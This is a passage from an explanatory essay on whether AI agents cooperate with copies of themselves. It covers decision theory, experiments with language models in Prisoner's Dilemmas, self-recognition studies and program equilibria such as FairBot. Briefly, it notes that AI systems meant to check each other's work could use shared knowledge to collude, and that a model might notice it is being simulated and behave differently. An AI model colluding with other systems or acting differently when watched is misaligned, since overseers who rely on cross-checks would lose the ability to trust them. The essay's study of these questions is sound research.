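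They conclude that EDT suits an agent that is part of the world it models, and that CDT suits one that stands outside it. They argue that a causal reasoner makes worse predictions because it ignores what its choice reveals. A causal reasoner can partly accept this. It can correctly predict from its own decision to defect that its copy will defect too, while refusing to count that prediction as a reason for choosing one act over another. Better predictions don't show that this refusal is a mistake.

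The agents in these proofs are also idealised. No computer could run them, and their predictions of each other agree partly because they all consult the same imaginary source of answers. Language models resemble them in one respect, since both learn to predict actions and observations in a single sequence. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that judge how similar they are from records of earlier play.

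### What a better self-model would change

A more capable agent might better understand how it decides, and so which differences between its prompt and its copy's matter. This would make its estimate of the link between their choices more accurate, but not necessarily higher. Suppose a run with a crude self-model thinks there is a 70% chance that its copy will choose as it does, and cooperates. With a better self-model, it might learn that its choice depends mainly on how hard the repair job is, and that the chance is really 40%. Under EDT, it should then defect. Another run might learn that a difference it had worried about doesn't matter, and start cooperating.

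An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) makes the same choice however strongly it believes that choice is correlated with its copy's. Suppose two pairs of exact copies have perfect self-models, and one pair follows CDT while the other follows evidential decision theory (EDT). The CDT agents correctly predict that their copies will defect, and the EDT agents correctly predict that theirs will cooperate, so their accurate self-knowledge gives neither pair a reason to change.

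## How language models act when told that they face a copy

Researchers have to put a language model in a game with a copy to find out how it acts, because nobody programs it to follow causal or evidential decision theory. In the simplest experiment, they describe a Prisoner's Dilemma to a model, tell it something about the other player, and record its move. Current models nearly always defect when told nothing about the other player. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in several one-shot games, whether or not the models reasoned at length before answering.

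### A similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the same payoffs as in the two runs with spare hours and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model what percentage similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They defined similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent had the same information and was seeking points for itself. Each model answered with a probability for each move, and the researchers collected ten answers at every step.

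When the researchers didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The ninth, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, both cooperated and defected in every condition, and a higher score made it only slightly more cooperative.

The score changed the behaviour of most of the others. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, some abruptly and some over several steps. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero as the score rose further.

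Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have acted out of self-interest, and their cooperation is not evidence that they care about their copies.

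Some models worked out the threshold explicitly. At a score of 60%, Gemini calculated that cooperating was worth 0.2 points more than defecting, regardless of what the other player would do when not mirroring it. At 80%, one run of Claude Haiku compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting. Haiku's figures assume that the opponent makes the opposite move whenever it doesn't match, in which case cooperating earns more points only above 75%. This may help explain why Claude's cooperation peaked at 80%, the first score above that threshold.

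At 100%, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is dominant, that an identical reasoner will notice this too, and that both players will therefore defect. The other models also assumed that an identical reasoner would think as they did, but concluded that both players would cooperate. As with the pairs of causal and evidential reasoners, each conclusion is correct for the model that reaches it.

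The score given to a model can also be inaccurate for that model. When the score is 80%, two runs of Claude Haiku that each cooperate 70% of the time, independently of each other, make the same move in only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of games.

Changing the payoffs gives the best evidence that some models use the score as a measure of how closely the two decisions are linked. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten made no real difference, as the theory predicts. In other games, mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points to each player, while a cooperator still gave up only one. The thresholds for these games are 20% and 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. With more time to reason, Gemini switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating near the calculated threshold, but it did not cooperate more overall.

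Other changes had effects that the theory doesn't explain. When the prompt gave the score as a difference ("30% different") instead of a similarity ("70% similar"), Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

The models cooperated much less when a third player was added. In this game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, where it becomes 1.5 units for the three players to share. If the other two each follow a contributor with probability *b*, the contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back ½ × (1 + 2*b*) on average. Contributing is worthwhile when *b* is above 1/2, the same threshold as with two players. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Claude Haiku never contributed, and only Gemini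 contributed often at scores of 60% and above. The models may have focused on the chance that both others would follow, which is only 25% at a score of 50%, and overlooked the gain from having just one follower.

### Scores that measure nothing relevant

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it comes from something related to the decision. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a test both agents had taken. The tests ranged from puzzles about decision theory to a questionnaire on career interests. The models responded to all of them in much the same way, even though the researchers had asked them to think hard about the test's relevance. Once the researchers named a test, whichever it was, Claude Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with the score and no longer collapsed near 100%.

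In two control conditions, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score came from the results. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated when this score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored these scores, as it had ignored all the others. Kundu and colleagues point out that people can be similarly superstitious and are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

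One could defend Gemini's response if Gemini had reason to think that its opponent also cooperates whenever it sees a high number, because the two players would then match even if the number is meaningless. But coin tosses are not evidence that the opponent responds to meaningless numbers in this way.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for the five models. One version was based on how often two models gave the same answers to a test. For the second, each model read the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, and judged how similar the other model was to itself. The models then played each other with these scores. The table shows their average payoffs, where 1 means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated.

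| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

With these payoffs, the average is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. If GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as it had before, the average could not exceed 1.8, so the better results in the table are close to the maximum. Those results also include games in which a model cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score and got nothing.

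The models judged similarity poorly on the exam questions. Their answers seldom matched, and when they received a score based on how often they matched, they almost always defected. But when they read each other's explanations, they judged themselves very similar and cooperated. Their judgements depended more on which model was judging than on which model it was reading about. They rated themselves less similar when they saw only the answers, so they seem to have mistaken a familiar style of explanation for a similar way of deciding.

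### A copy or just a good match

A model that cooperates when told that it faces a copy of itself may do so because the other player is the same model, or only because it expects the other player to make the same choice. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by telling the model in some games that it faces an unrelated player that decides as it does, and in others that it faces a copy that may decide differently. The table shows when each explanation predicts cooperation.

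| What the model hears about the other player | If identity matters | If expected matching matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, will decide alike | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Same model, may well decide differently | Cooperate | Defect |
| Different model, will decide alike | Defect | Cooperate |
| Different model, may well decide differently | Defect | Defect |

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. This supports the explanation based on matching, because being the same model did not increase cooperation once the players expected to decide alike.

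If this result holds generally, a model does not favour its copies simply because they are copies. It would cooperate just as readily with a competitor's model that it expected to make the same choice, and it would stop cooperating with a copy whose instructions made the same choice unlikely. Identity could still matter indirectly, because a model told only that it faces a copy may infer that they will choose alike.

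Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families. The same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families, perhaps because some models associate rationality with dominance reasoning and others with superrationality. Five to ten test scenarios per model were enough to predict, on average, about half the variation in that model's behaviour in new scenarios.

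### Twenty rounds against "yourself"

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two models play a game of twenty rounds. Each model received 10 points a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so for every point a model contributed, it lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. The models knew how many rounds there would be and saw the results after each one.

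In some games, the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others that it was playing itself. In the first two studies, GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3, so it was false to tell them they were playing themselves. The researchers also told some models to put the common good first and others to maximise their own payoff. The second study used different wording, no longer asked for reasoning before each move, and stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round when told it was playing itself than when told it was playing another AI agent, in games where both players had the same instruction.

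| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Own payoff, first study | Own payoff, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models contributed more when told they were playing themselves, while public-spirited models contributed less. One possible explanation is that models expect a copy to share their aims and abilities. Long and Teplica suggest that public-spirited models may have become wary of an equally capable opponent. Another possibility is that selfish players contribute little to begin with and public-spirited ones a lot, so anything that disrupts their usual play will move both groups towards the middle.

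There are signs that the repeated reminders affected one model, Claude Sonnet 4. It sometimes treated the restated rules as a hint to change its strategy, and in one game it complained of "the SEVENTH reminder". Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds, but all came from games in which it had been told it was playing itself. In the second study, the effects were much smaller and several changed direction. Long and Teplica still see the same effect in a weaker form, but the table gives little reason to expect a stable one. They also changed three things at once, so it is unclear which mattered.

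The false statement that they faced a copy still benefited the selfish players in the first study, because both believed it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together put about 6.2 more points into the pool each round, which returned about 5 to each of them. After subtracting their own extra contributions, GPT-4o gained about 2 points a round and Claude 1.7. If only GPT-4o had believed the statement and contributed its extra 3 points, it would have lost 0.6 points a round and Claude would have gained 2.4.

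The third study used real copies. Four runs of one model played together with identical instructions, and only what they were told about each other varied. With the public-spirited instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 contributed less. Being told made no significant difference to Claude under the selfish instruction, or to GPT-4o under any instruction. Neither being copies nor knowing it was therefore enough to produce a consistent effect. The game is also a poor test of evidential reasoning, because a model may contribute to win the others' cooperation in later rounds.

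### Similarity that nobody mentions

Two models might cooperate better because they are alike, even if neither is told so. To test this, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 openly available models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself. They gave the models the same texts and counted two models as similar if texts that produced similar internal patterns of numbers in one also did so in the other.

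Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

More similar pairs of models did better in all four games meant to test cooperation. In one game, a player gives a one-word hint for a secret word and the other tries to guess it. According to the statistical model, the most similar pairs would guess about 66% more words than the least similar ones. The relationship remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for the models' sizes and differences in their performance. It was strongest for similarity in the early stages of processing, which suggests that shared associations between words and meanings matter more than similar reasoning about strategy.

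These games mostly test whether the players can cooperate. Neither player in the guessing game gains by misleading the other. In another game, both players choose a number up to 100 and score more the closer they are to two thirds of the average, so they need to predict each other. Identical players can still do badly. If both choose 60, the target is 40 and each misses by 20. Only one of the four games, in which players contribute money to a common pot, offers much temptation to take advantage of a generous partner.

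The study also only observed which pairs did well. It didn't make two models more alike and measure the result, so something else that similar models share, such as training on the same texts, could explain both the similarity and the better play.

### Recognising one's own text

Outside an experiment, an agent may have to judge from the other agent's messages alone whether it faces a copy. Early tests suggested that language models were bad at recognising their own writing. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) had models write "security questions" whose answers should reveal who had given them. When asked to pick out their own answer from several, the models tended to choose the best one, whoever had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most were right less than 90% of the time. If each model wrote a tenth of the texts, a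 model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports much better recognition, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct able to tell its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two. Results may depend heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the question.

A model can also react to its own text without reporting that it recognises it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models each read its own answers and the others' to the same twenty questions. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Every model's entropy was lowest when it read its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters (the adjustable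 numbers inside a model) and grew with size up to about seventy billion. It was also absent in a model trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant.

A copy's message would normally arrive in the user's turn. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect also appeared there, although it was weaker than in the model's own turn. Giving the writer and the reader different personas, such as a pirate and a scientist, raised the entropy somewhat, so a copy with a different role may seem less familiar than one with the same role.

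G. and Lindsey also found that models can report whether someone else has inserted words into their reply. But the models do this through a different internal mechanism, which becomes active only when they need to answer that question. A model may therefore find a copy's messages easy to predict without concluding that it is talking to a copy.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for an internal signal that distinguishes a model's own messages from everything else in a conversation. Of 25 openly available models, 13 had one. Six of those 13 still couldn't recognise their own messages, and no model without the signal could. Altering the signal removed this recognition and changed which role a model took in a game in which it wasn't asked who had written what, so the signal affects behaviour. However, a message in the model's part of a conversation may not have been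 generated by that model. Keeping track of which messages are in its own part helps an agent follow a conversation, but it wouldn't necessarily help the agent notice that the other participant is a copy.

### Knowing how one behaves

An agent can use its self-model to predict a copy only if it knows its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models know theirs. They measured how models behave in nine sets of situations. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the models to predict their own rates.

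When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions of their own behaviour and what they did was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well (0.28). What other models said about themselves predicted that behaviour better (0.35). The largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed from that of other assistants.

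The models also estimated rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model biased in its own favour in this way might overestimate how trustworthy its copy is. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

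None of the nine sets of situations involved a game against a copy, and a model may predict its choices in a simple payoff table better than its responses to an objecting user. Still, the results are consistent with those of Za and colleagues. A model that has only a general theory of AI agents has little basis for predicting different behaviour from a copy and a stranger, unless someone tells it that one of them will decide as it does.

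The experiments with similarity scores give only limited evidence about self-modelling, because the score replaces the estimate that a model would otherwise need a self-model to make. Kundu and colleagues' results show that several models can turn a given estimate into a sensible decision. When the models had to make the estimate themselves by reading another's reasoning, they were much less reliable.

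### From hearing about a copy to meeting one

In most of these experiments, the researchers tell both players how similar they are and that the other player knows it too. Two agents that meet while working get no such announcement, so one may recognise the other without being recognised.

Suppose a run cooperates only with agents it recognises as copies, and its copy has the same policy but recognises the run only 80% of the time. The copy then mirrors the run's choice with a probability of 80% and otherwise defects. An evidential reasoner should still cooperate, because the threshold for cooperating is 50%. But if half the agents the run takes for copies are strangers who always defect, the probability of mirroring falls to 40%, and the run should defect. Agents may therefore fail to cooperate with their copies in practice, even if they always cooperate when a researcher tells them that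 they face a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues came closer to a real meeting between agents in their experiments on language models. Their agents had to infer how similar they were from records, instead of being given a score. The records covered either all the agents' earlier games with each other or how each had played against the same set of other characters. An agent with such records can check a claim of similarity against behaviour. But the records also show how cooperative its opponent has been, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent cooperates for that reason or because of the similarity.

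A deployed agent must also allow for false claims of similarity. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate agents with made-up similarity scores, and a model that cooperates on the basis of coin tosses would be an easy target. An agent that always defects can gain 3 points to the model's 0 by persuading it that they think alike.

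## Programs that can read each other's code

An agent that can read another's code does not have to rely on claims that the two are similar. Suppose the company lets each of the two runs write a short program to decide what happens to its spare hour. A server gives each program the full text of the other, runs both, and carries out the moves they return. In this setup, called a program game, the runs are still the players, but each one chooses a program, which determines its move.

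In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program, and neither can gain by submitting a different one while the other's stays the same. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term, building on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

A causal decision theorist can play this game without revising its views, because its choice of program affects the other player's move. The other player's program reads that program before choosing a move. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that taking the perspective of whoever submits the program avoids the dispute over how to act towards an exact copy.

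### Comparing two files

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described this program in the 1980s, and Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later did too. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

If both runs submit CliqueBot, each program finds a match and cooperates, and each run gets 2. If one run submits a different program instead, the other run's CliqueBot finds the difference and defects, and no program can get more than 1 against a defector. Switching would therefore cut the run's payoff from 2 to at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

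This kind of cooperation requires a lot of transparency but almost no intelligence. CliqueBot only compares its code with the other program's, which any computer can do. It doesn't have to predict what its copy will do or value its copy's payoff. Two very weak models could cooperate this way if they could read each other's programs, but even very strong models couldn't without that access.

The same trick can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, named after a similar result about repeated games, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, as long as every player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold it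 to when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 for each of the two runs.

Suppose that run A always cooperates and run B cooperates two thirds of the time. A then gets 4/3 on average and B gets 7/3. Each run can submit a program that plays its part in this arrangement if the other run has submitted the expected program, and defects otherwise. If A submitted any other program, B's program would defect and A would get at most 1, so A does worse by switching. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither run can gain by changing its program when the other's defects without reading it.

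In some games, letting programs read each other's code creates equilibria that are worse for everyone than the ordinary one. Suppose that each run has fixed four bugs and can give up one of its fixes to undo two of the other's. Without programs, neither has a reason to do this, and both keep 4. But each could submit a program that sabotages the other half the time if the two programs match, and always if they don't. On average, each run then loses half a fix through its own sabotage and one through the other's, which leaves 2.5. A run that submitted anything else would always be sabotaged and keep at most 2. More capable runs might see that both would be better off without these programs, but neither would gain by switching alone.

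### Why exact matching is brittle

CliqueBot defects against a version of itself with one extra comment in the code, and that version defects back. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

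With language models, it isn't obvious which files to compare, because the two runs have the same weights but different prompts. They would never match if they compared everything, but if they compared only their weights, a run whose prompt told it to keep its hour would pass the test. The test needs to establish whether the differences affect the other run's move, and comparing files can't do that.

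### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program tries to predict what the other will do. It can't run the other program and copy the result, because if both did this, each would run the other forever. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof instead. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

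When two FairBots meet, they both cooperate. This may be surprising, because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof. It relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it is provable. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

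Call the two programs A and B. The proof goes as follows.

1. A cooperates if it finds a proof that B cooperates. So if "B cooperates" is provable, A cooperates.
2. B has the same rule. So if "A cooperates" is provable, B cooperates.
3. If "both cooperate" is provable, then so is each half of it, and by the first two steps both programs cooperate.
4. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. Getting this far takes only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the formal system can prove it too.
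5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "both cooperate". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, because a program that cooperates with FairBot gets at most 2 and one that defects against it gets 1.

Whether two copies of a program cooperate depends on what they try to prove. One program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it both defect, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same as for two copies of FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the open question of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Exchanging the two words throughout turns each program into the other, and any valid proof into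 another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates.

Real computers can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the same payoffs as the two runs and limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two FairBots defect. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which shows that they cooperate once *k* is large enough. The proof has to mention *k*, but writing a million takes only seven digits, so the limit grows much faster than the length of the proof. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do. None gave the right answer for a valid reason, and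 Critch had also guessed wrong at first.

The limited FairBots can cooperate without being copies of each other. Critch shows that any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as their limits on proof length are large enough and are higher for opponents with longer code.

FairBot misses a chance to earn more, because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It is therefore better than FairBot at pursuing its own payoff, getting 3 rather than 2 from the unconditional cooperator, and it still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. But no program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write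 an opponent that singles it out for punishment.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether these results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Agents rarely have a reliable way to exchange code, and the searches could take impossibly long. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

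### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is often easier than proving things about it, if the two programs can avoid an endless loop of running each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

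When two copies of this program, A and B, meet, A may simulate B, which may simulate A, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability *e* of stopping it, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. If *e* is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average and has about a 0.5% chance of going past fifty. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program does the same as the one it simulated, so A and B always cooperate.

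A small *e* makes the chains long, but a large one makes the program easy to exploit. A program that always defects gets 3 when the simulating program cooperates unconditionally and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 3*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 2*e*. Cooperating would get it 2, so defecting gains it nothing as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

| *e* | Average number of programs in a chain between copies | Payoff for always defecting against the simulator | Simulator's payoff against a constant defector |
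|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help the opponent either. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the simulator cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*). When *e* is below 1/2, this payoff is highest when *q* is 1.

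The simulated program gets the same input as the real one, so it can't behave well only when it is being simulated. That may not be true of a language model, which might notice signs that it is in a simulation.

### Different designs that cooperate

These repairs would be of limited use if each worked only between copies. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, checked four of them against each other: FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector with probability *e*, so PrudentBot has to relax its test slightly and not require certain defection there. With that change, every pair cooperates and is an equilibrium, as long as *e* is small enough.

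FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. If the simulating program provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either unconditionally or by copying. It is therefore provable that if the simulating program provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the simulating program then provably cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. Oesterheld explains that playing against the simulating program is like playing against a copy, because it does whatever its opponent does.

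CliqueBot and the other four programs defect against each other. CliqueBot is the only one of the five that requires its partner to be a copy. The others require only that the partner's cooperation depend on theirs in a way they can check, and either a copy or a different program may meet that condition.

### Three or more players

Simulation gets harder with more agents. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. If *e* is below 1/2, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never end.

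Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It simulates the other programs with the beginning of the list removed, which places them in earlier rounds. Each simulation has fewer rounds before it, so the process stops. The programs would still take too long on average when *e* is small, because they repeat the same simulations many times, but saving the results avoids this. With a shared list, programs that simulate each other can support almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and also some that need the players to coordinate their random choices.

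Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, programs that simulate each other can't reach some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem without a shared list of random numbers. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10, but a lone defector gets 14. The other two can hold the defector to 9 by hiring a lawyer, but only if both do so. A pirate can submit a program that uses its own random number to defect in three quarters of cases. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with different random numbers, so one may see a defection when the other sees cooperation. They therefore don't hire the lawyer together often enough, and the defector gets more than 10.6 pieces on average, compared with 10 if everyone cooperates.

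The problem disappears in games where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The two runs are playing such a game, because giving an hour away always adds two bugs to the other run's total and keeping it always adds one to the run's own.

### Seeing only one number

Complete access to code is rare in practice, and a model can't easily take another model of the same size as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* therefore examines what players can achieve if their programs receive only a single number measuring how different the programs are.

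Suppose each player's program receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than a threshold the player has picked. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus some noise, which is drawn separately for each player and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both players pick a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so neither program receives a number above 1 and both always cooperate.

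If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, to 0.9, it receives a number between 0.1 and 1.1 and defects 20% of the time. The other player's program receives a number in the same range, but its threshold is still 1, so it defects only 10% of the time. The table shows what the player with the lower threshold gets if help is worth two bugs, as it is for the two runs, or three.

| Threshold lowered by | This player defects | The other defects | Payoff if help is worth 2 | Payoff if help is worth 3 |
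|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |

With the two runs' payoffs, a player gains nothing by lowering its threshold and, up to 0.5, loses nothing. When help is worth three bugs, a player always loses something by lowering its threshold, so cooperation is more secure. Thresholds of 0 or less give a second kind of equilibrium, in which the players defect even against exact copies.

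The paper also proves a folk theorem. For every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Many of those measures are contrived, though, and more natural ones rule out the lopsided outcomes. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, is lowest between copies, and reveals nothing useful when it is high. Then, in symmetric games where each move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The proof relies on the fact that a player getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Similarity can therefore help players avoid some of the unfair equilibria that full transparency allows.

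### Which programs survive

A theorem about equilibria doesn't show which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when each pair in a small collection of programs meets. Their main analysis uses eight programs, and they repeated it with seven, ten and twelve. The proof checker Lean verified the result for every pair, although a few results depend on an unsolved question about proof length. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. These payoffs differ slightly from those in the two runs.

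The equilibria among the eight programs fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get a payoff of 2. In the second, both always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which the players choose at random among three programs and get 1.5 on average. They pick an unconditional cooperator half the time, and otherwise one of two programs that test how the opponent treats others. The length-limited FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with probability at least 1/9.

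Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. From random starting points, every population of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations in the collection of ten. Sometimes only FairBot survived, but more often it survived alongside an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. Those two are easier to exploit, and other programs in the collection could invade a population of either one alone, but none could do better against a population of FairBots than FairBot itself.

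Nobody knows whether FairBot can prove, within the same length limit, that another program's search would fail. It must prove this when the other program cooperates only because its own search found nothing. The main results assume that the proof can't fit within the limit. If it can, about 96% of the populations of eight programs still reach full cooperation.

The study also looked at programs that have only partial information. Each program is given a probability for every program its opponent might be, and it cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is high enough. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes. When the programs required a probability of at least 80% and the information came from behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 47%. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium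 appeared and every simulated population reached it. The transparency needed for cooperation was 14% when the programs required a probability of 50%, and 100% when they required certainty.

The exact thresholds mean little outside these tiny collections of hand-picked programs. The sudden change is more interesting because it suggests that a small increase in what agents know about each other could have a large effect. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

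### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A run could show the other run a FairBot and then use a program that defects. If the fake passes, the faking run gets 3. If the other run detects it and defects, both get 1. If the probability of detection is *c*, faking yields 3 − 2*c* on average, compared with 2 for honest cooperation. The check therefore has to catch at least half of all fakes for honest cooperation to do at least as well as faking.

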